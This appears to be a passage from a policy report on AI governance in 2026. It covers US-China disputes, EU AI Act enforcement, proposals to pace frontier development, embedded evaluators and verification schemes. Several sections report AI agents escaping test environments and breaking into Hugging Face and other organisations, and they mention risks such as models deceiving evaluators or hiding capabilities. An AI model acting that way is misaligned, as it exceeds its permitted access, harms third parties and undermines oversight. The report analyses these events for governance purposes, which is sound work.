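The most direct evidence would be the American companies' own records of who queried their models and what they asked. These records can show that an account collected answers in bulk, but not how much of a finished model's ability came from those answers. An accused company also cannot easily defend itself if it has not seen the records.

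The test results provide weaker evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did poorly at exploits. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards that limit what anyone could copy from them about exploits. But a company with fewer chips, or less interest in hacking, could get the same results without copying anything.

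China's Commerce Ministry responded on 27 July to reports that senior American officials wanted to investigate Chinese AI companies and might impose sanctions. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called the American conduct a typical form of "AI hegemony", according to People's Daily's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry promised "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed China's interests, but also asked for more dialogue on AI. The statement came four days after the British and American report on K3 and did not mention government testing.

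The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out at nearly the same time as American ones and that some had reached leading levels. Similar release dates make it unlikely that Chinese developers copied much from the newest American models, but they could still have copied from older ones. If CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is right, they had plenty of time to do so.

The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though it named none. China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry accused Washington of a double standard. This defence implies that distillation is normal, which is different from denying the accusation. It also leaves out whether the models' developers allowed it. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro lets users modify and redistribute the model, subject to conditions for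 large businesses, whereas OpenAI objects to what Chinese companies did with its models. If Washington proposed a ban on unauthorised distillation that also bound American companies, Beijing's response would help to show whether unequal treatment was its main complaint.

### Chinese standards

In July 2026 Chinese authorities began work on their own AI safety benchmark, which covers problems such as data leaks and false statements, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promoted a new international AI organisation that month and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

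On 14 September a national standards committee supervised by the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that models might acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. American developers worry about the same risks, so the two countries' concerns overlap more than the dispute over testing suggests.

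The framework does not require developers to test for these dangers. It imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, according to SemiAnalysis, an American research firm cited in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31, but only nine of those had results published by launch. It gave no comparable figures for American companies and stressed that Chinese developers may have run tests without publishing them. But unpublished tests cannot change how foreign buyers view CAISI's results.

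A framework without such duties gives American developers little to accept or refuse. China could put them in the same position as DeepSeek and Z.ai only for models whose weights they publish, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. To test GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, a Chinese institute would need access through the developer's service or a reseller. The developer could block that access and would not have to provide the unfiltered versions that CAISI used.

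## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

An American developer can refuse to let a Chinese institute test its model, but it risks a fine if it refuses the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, allows the European Commission to demand documents and model access from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. According to the Commission's guidance, this applies wherever the company is based. Foreign developers had no vote on the Act or on the Code of Practice that sets out how to comply with it, but they took part in a long consultation on the Code, and most of the large ones signed it.

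### How the EU wrote the rules

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament pushed to add them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral was based in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, so European developers, unlike American and Chinese ones, had governments with votes on the law. Under the eventual compromise, the Act states the duties in general terms and a code supplies the detail.

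The Act gave developers a privileged place in writing the Code. Under the article reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, "may invite all providers" to help write it, while academics and civil society "may support the process". In practice, the Commission let anyone with a relevant interest apply by 25 August 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants joined. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups and wrote the text. Developers also had their own workshops with these experts, starting on 23 October, according to the Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the workshops gave the industry too much influence.

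The experts circulated three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about three months late. Some changes suited the developers. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory had to assess and onto an optional list, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final Code kept the shorter mandatory list but told signatories to consider threats to fundamental rights when they looked for other risks. It also dropped the third draft's request that developers make reasonable efforts to check the copyright status of data they obtained from others.

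It is hard to say how much of this the companies achieved, because governments and copyright holders were also lobbying and the experts did not say who prompted each change. The developers did not get everything they wanted. The Code still contains copyright commitments that several of them disliked, and it still calls for independent outside evaluators of the riskiest models, with exceptions. Developers had no veto over the Code, which the Commission and the member states approved on 1 August 2025.

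### What the AI Office can check

The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". As Arab 48 explains, developers of these models must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company can prove compliance by following the Code or by other means, but it must obey the Act either way.

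These duties began on 2 August 2025, with a longer deadline for models already on the market, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. The Commission says it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If these fail, it can send a formal request for information, which must specify the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the developer "shall supply" the requested information.

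The next step is an evaluation of the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, independent experts may carry it out, and the Commission can request the source code or access through the developer's online interface. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules also covered model weights and the computers that host the model. Inspecting the weights would pose a much greater security risk than requesting documents. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

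Fines have an upper limit, given in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026):

maximum fine = €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so a fine based on that year could have reached about $5 billion. The airlines that refused to report their emissions to the EU did not face penalties this large.

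Much of the regime still relies on what companies report about themselves. Three campaign groups criticised this in an open letter to European leaders, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026). The Commission also has a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models, so it can learn about developers from people who don't speak for them.

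### Who signed

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Microsoft also signed. Most announced that they would sign in the three weeks between the Code's publication and 2 August 2025, when the duties began.

Some companies signed the Code despite reservations about the EU's rules. Early that July, Mistral joined more than 40 European companies in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years, and a week later it said it would sign the Code. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets, which comes close to compliance under protest. Anthropic had to do little that was new under the Code because it already had a published policy for assessing dangerous capabilities.

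Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It said other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. On 18 July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". This objection is partly about procedure, since it implies that the drafters used a voluntary code to add duties that legislators had not passed. Meta also had a practical reason to avoid new copyright commitments, because authors and publishers were suing it over its training data. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed despite facing similar lawsuits. In 2024 Meta had already withheld from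 Europe its models that handle both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation, though its main dispute at that time was over privacy law.

No Chinese developer appeared on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published on 1 August 2025. Some may have had little reason to sign the safety chapter, because it applies only to models with systemic risk. A common estimate of the computing power used in training is

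operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, although the Commission can put a smaller model in this class on other grounds. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk.

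Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had signed voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, so it evidently did not object to every foreign statement on AI safety. But the Seoul commitments were less of a burden to sign, because they gave no foreign authority a right to demand documents.

### Washington's objections

The Commission consulted American companies, but their government had no part in the drafting and opposed the result. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in its existing form. American companies still signed the final version that summer.

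The trade threats targeted European digital laws in general rather than the AI Act specifically. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules on online services and markets he considered discriminatory. That December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as one they could affect. Both threats gave the Commission a reason to be careful about fining American developers.

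Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Washington also objects to international rules on AI, arguing that they hold back innovation. Uuk also reports criticism within Europe that enforcement of the Act is slow and under-resourced. To outsiders, caution about American retaliation could look much like slow, under-resourced enforcement, but the Commission has continued to fine American companies. In July 2026, it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment.

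### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the EU, calls the AI Office's earlier approach "very cooperative". MLex reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten of the companies had received questions about security and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed Chinese companies were among the recipients.

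Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice and how they monitor the model's use. The Commission sent the copyright requests to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Virkkunen said that some leading developers received no security request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

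The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies are legally required to answer, but according to Euractiv they risk a fine only if they also ignore a second request. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that on 27 August the Commission's spokesman still described the process as a dialogue and declined to name the recipients.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reports that both companies had told the Commission before making the incidents public. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests,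 according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the broadcaster Euronews.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies replied on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek.

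On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin say the exemption covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's wording gives this view some support, since developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covers all internal testing, the AI Office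 could demand a developer's safety plans but do little when an experiment went wrong before release.

### Whether consultation produced acceptance

The long list of signatories is only weak evidence that consultation leads developers to accept rules. The Vietnamese experiment had a comparison group of firms that were not invited to comment. The EU invited every developer, so it is unknown how many would have signed a code that the Commission had written alone.

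xAI's decision suggests that the content mattered more than the procedure. All three chapters came out of the same consultation, yet xAI accepted one and rejected two. Meta had the same chance to take part as Google and drew the opposite conclusion.

The Commission also promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and said it might count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. It warned in its guidelines that developers who did not sign could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Access to the European market does little to explain the signatures, because every developer selling there must obey the Act, including Meta, which did not sign. Market access better explains why developers that disliked the Act kept selling in Europe.

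Consultation may have had more effect on how companies behaved afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents early and volunteered documents, as companies that accepted its authority might do. But the Act required them to report serious incidents, and both knew the Commission would soon be able to compel them to cooperate.

### Whether refusal brought a cost

By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that refusing to sign had hurt Meta. The company had received no fine under the AI Act, and when Euractiv asked in August whether the Commission had contacted it, Meta did not immediately reply. The Commission may have questioned Meta more closely in private, as its guidelines had warned.

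OpenAI and Anthropic, the first companies to face possible proceedings, had both signed the Code. The reason was the summer's hacking incidents rather than their signatures, but signing did not protect them. MLex also mentions models from Meta, which did not sign, in connection with the incidents, yet Bloomberg's sources named only OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of the planned proceedings. The incidents may have differed in seriousness, so this does not show that Meta gained by refusing to sign, but it gives no support to the claim that refusing put it at a disadvantage.

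Companies that did not answer the Commission's informal questions about copyright received formal ones and faced a possible fine. A developer could apparently refuse to sign the Code with few consequences as long as it kept answering the Commission's questions.

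## Proposals to pace AI development in 2026, and the replies to them

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes checks that would apply first to Anthropic, then to its rivals and eventually to China. Anthropic could apply the first part to itself, but the essay binds nobody else, and only governments could make the rest a verification regime. The replies still matter because rival companies and the Chinese state press were responding to a plan they had not helped to write.

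### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems unrelated to their task, also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders would confirm it, while training and technical progress continued.

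In the first step, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei thinks this step would make any promise about pace verifiable, and compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to the step at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other developers. The proposal's designer was therefore the first to accept its checks, whereas under the Baruch Plan the United States would have given up its advantage last.

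In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He says the steps need not come strictly in this order. If they did, China would join after others had settled the standards.

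In July, some AI company employees signed a letter asking for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. According to Fortune (2026), they also wanted international coordination in building the tools for this. Foreign governments and developers could then have helped design the checks.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. Amodei continued to reject a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

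American critics objected to the plan on different grounds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The second objection is the familiar complaint that checks preserve the designer's lead, applied to companies instead of states. It is weaker against the first step, in which Anthropic gives up some secrecy without holding back a competitor. Limits on the rate of progress are more open to the objection, because holding every company to the same rate keeps the leader ahead.

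Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the plan requires too little. He regards even Anthropic's highest safety standards as "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful management can make the risks very small. Including more parties in the drafting would address Karpf's objection but not Zvi's, which is to the plan's content.

### Praise and promises from rival companies

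Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the only one of the four leading rivals to make a specific promise, which was to give independent evaluators employee-like access. He also agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and said this had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*; Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). He did not commit OpenAI to a particular limit on the pace of development.

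Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This differs from Amodei's plan. Delaying releases would not prevent the acceleration that worried Amodei, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. It also would not address attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which took place during a test rather than through a public product.

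Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, but it mentions no commitment from him to admit evaluators. At the end of September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called a different document, a White House accord on internal controls and audits, "a significant positive step". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces his post, which was about whether AI works as intended and did not mention slowing down.

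The experiments on reactive devaluation suggest that competitors would distrust a plan from Anthropic, and Altman and Musk had obvious commercial reasons to do so. Their quick agreement is only weak evidence against that expectation, because the essay contained no deadline or penalty and agreeing committed them to almost nothing. OpenAI had also just been responsible for the incident Amodei used as his main example, so it would have been awkward for Altman to reject outside scrutiny.

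### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had admitted six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

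Publication had been the hardest point to settle. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly proposed its own terms for the industry, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access. Under the arrangement announced the next day, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

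Anthropic's arrangement with METR applies managed access to a company. Anthropic shows METR its safeguards and training process but generally withholds the architecture, much as Brazil covered only its centrifuges. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. The company says it will usually try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a good enough reason. The METR team works separately from METR's other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These terms fit the view that companies mostly fear competitors copying their work.

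METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, subject to removals that the evaluator can challenge | None announced with METR's appointment |
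| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may give SecureBio wider rights afterwards. An evaluator in the first tier can't publish a finding that the company wants to suppress, so its published reports are weaker evidence than METR's, even if the work is equally careful.

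Another partner, the consulting firm Accenture, raises a problem of independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Anthropic also says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has an interest in keeping a partner happy. In mid-October Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with less access and weaker publication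 rights.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said they would spend most of their time reading what Anthropic produces, and that important material would go unreviewed. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, which weakens Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners. Bank examiners also answer to a public authority with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law obliges it to let METR stay.

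OpenAI had not reached this stage in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, access to OpenAI's buildings and computers would be less useful than it appears, because an embedded team depends on staff who are willing to tell it where to look.

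METR's team at Anthropic is therefore the only clear case of embedded evaluation from the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had designed the idea and could negotiate every term, so the case is little evidence of how a company would receive evaluators on terms written by someone else. The dispute over publication is more informative, because even a company that had volunteered for inspection first tried to control what the inspectors could say. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open only recently.

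### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Under the accord's four layers of control, a company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator also checks it, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

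The accord is not a law. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards, and the text states that it may later make sense to put these steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

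Amodei has since said that the accord advocated steps similar to his own, which is only partly true. Both involve an outsider, but the accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could do that in a short annual visit, using documents the company had selected, and report only to the board. The accord's wording does not require the terms METR obtained on permanent access and publication. Its four-layer scheme also does not address the pace of development, so a company can comply in full without slowing down.

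Meta, which had refused the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI, which had accepted only its safety chapter, both signed the accord. The accord, like the Code, calls for outside evaluation, so their signing suggests that they had no fundamental objection to outside evaluators. They may have preferred the accord because it came from their own government, but they also gave up little by signing it, since it contained no copyright commitments and gave nobody the power to demand documents or impose fines. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and a company that stayed away risked displeasing him.

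### Beijing's objections

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". In the passage Alberto quotes, it also accused Washington of wanting to keep its dominance in advanced technology and to exclude China from global AI governance. Each of these complaints would need a different concession.

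The charge of exclusion is about who writes the standards. China could expect to encounter them only after democratic governments and companies had agreed on them, and it would have much less reason to complain if it helped write them from the start. Amodei had given Beijing reason to expect that it would not. The Decoder described an essay he published in June as treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies that would use export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

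The complaint about technological barriers concerns chips. In the September essay, Amodei supported limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stronger protection against the theft and distillation of American models. In November, he restated his third step as seeking international coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Including China in the drafting would not answer this objection, because China would still be unable to buy the chips.

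The remaining complaint, that the United States wants to preserve its lead, is connected to the chip controls in a way that is easy to miss. Amodei's first two steps would slow companies in democratic countries and leave Chinese companies alone, which should help China to catch up. Measuring the gap in months of progress at the normal speed,

new gap = old gap − (Chinese pace − American pace) × months elapsed

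where a pace of 1 is the normal speed. Suppose that Chinese developers are eight months behind, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continued as before, the gap would shrink to 8 − (1 − 0.5) × 12, or 2 months. It would stay at eight months only if something held Chinese developers to half speed as well. In reality an American slowdown might slow them somewhat, because they learn from American models and research, but probably not by as much.

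Amodei says that pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". For that to be true, China must slow down too, either through an agreement it accepts or through a chip shortage imposed on it. The Global Times is reasonably suspicious on this point, although it omits that a voluntary American slowdown without chip controls would benefit China. The Chinese government may not share every part of the newspaper's argument.

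At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others, InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. InfoCom connects these remarks with American export controls. At the White House on 24 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, Xi repeated the point about human control and asked for fair treatment of Chinese companies in the United States, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. In public, he therefore objected more to American restrictions on China than to safety measures, but nobody had yet asked him to accept a limit on the speed of Chinese development or an inspector to check compliance.

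### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China already had its own forum when Amodei wrote. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in the city. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* traces the organization to a July 2025 proposal by Premier Li Qiang, and says no country had publicly joined in the year before the ceremony. The organization responds to the earlier pattern in which Western governments founded most of the bodies that discuss AI rules, rather than to Amodei.

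The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, but no major Western democracy. AI Central cites an academic study that compared the organisation with fifteen other bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put economic development at the centre of its work. China offers help with economic development, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. A government could join for those benefits even if it had no objection to American rules.

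Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement promises "extensive consultation" and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Neither this account nor the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions inspections, reporting duties or a way of judging compliance. The organisation is a counter-regime in that it is a rival forum, but without inspectors like those of Brazil and Argentina's nuclear agency, China cannot yet offer it as a substitute for other checks.

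Membership has not protected countries from American rules either. The November rule on chip licences applies to three of the founding members, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, and Malaysia promised to comply. A country that depends on American chips can belong to a forum based in Shanghai and also obey an American export rule, at least while the forum requires nothing that conflicts with the rule.

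### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met in Washington in late September and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that, according to the American fact sheet, the two countries agreed at the first meeting to use the term "super intelligence" and established a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. They were to hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

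China's statement used another name, the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Each government had also described the 2022 audit agreement in its own terms. The different names allowed Trump to present his vocabulary as a joint decision while Beijing kept the ordinary word, and they did not change what the dialogue would do.

An incident channel can help prevent a misunderstanding. For example, if an AI agent from one country attacks computers in the other, the first country's government can use the channel to explain that nobody ordered the attack. But each side decides what to report. Yeni Safak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus* also covers the fact sheet, and neither outlet's account of its AI provisions includes a duty to disclose incidents, a right to ask for evidence or any inspection. Amodei applauded the channel in his November essay, though it falls well short of the coordination he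 wants.

The dialogue had begun by 11 November, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced it, according to a report linked in Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He called the agreement separate from the competition between the two countries, in which the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" and that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He had rejected a general slowdown in September, and nothing he said after Shenzhen suggests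 he had changed his mind.

The Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This statement is consistent with Bessent's version, but it does not mention military decisions, so a government could accept it without promising anything about its armed forces.

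The two countries had been clearer in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed at a summit in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the commitment, and the official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, but the clearest evidence for its military part is an interview with an American minister.

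Neither version comes with any verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much human involvement is enough. Checking such a promise would be exceptionally intrusive, because an inspector would have to see how an army passes orders and what its software can do without them. Even then, the inspector could not be sure that officers would follow the same procedure in a war. An unverified promise may have been the only one available, since Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that both sides would refuse inspections that reveal what an enemy would most like to know.

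American chip policy became stricter during the same week. The Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres three days before the summit, and Xi still met Trump. After the summit, Bessent said the administration would ensure that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Export controls evidently do not stop Beijing from talking about AI or endorsing human control in general terms, despite what its newspapers say about technological barriers. It is less clear whether China would accept foreign checks on its AI developers while those controls remain, and Washington had not publicly raised the question by early December.

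## Draft AI agreements and the states that did not write them

Governments have not yet negotiated foreign checks on AI development, but researchers have worked out in some detail how they could operate. Nearly all of these researchers are at Western institutions, so a government elsewhere that received one of their plans from Washington or Brussels would have had no part in designing it. That government would want to know whether the checks would expose its secrets and who would control the inspectors. The plans cover secrecy in far more detail than control of the inspectors.

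### Checking a computation without seeing it

An inspector checking whether a data centre has trained a forbidden model would ideally read its code, training data and results. The host cannot allow this because these materials are among its most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that machines read them instead, in a building that both governments have checked.

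The two governments would start by inspecting the host's data centre and installing sensors to detect tampering. While the data centre runs, its equipment would turn each batch of data into a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the data without revealing it. A common way to make one is

commitment = hash(data + secret random number)

A hash is a calculation that is easy to perform and practically impossible to reverse. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different string, so the host cannot substitute other data later. The inspector receives only the strings, and the random number stops the inspector from guessing the data and testing each guess.

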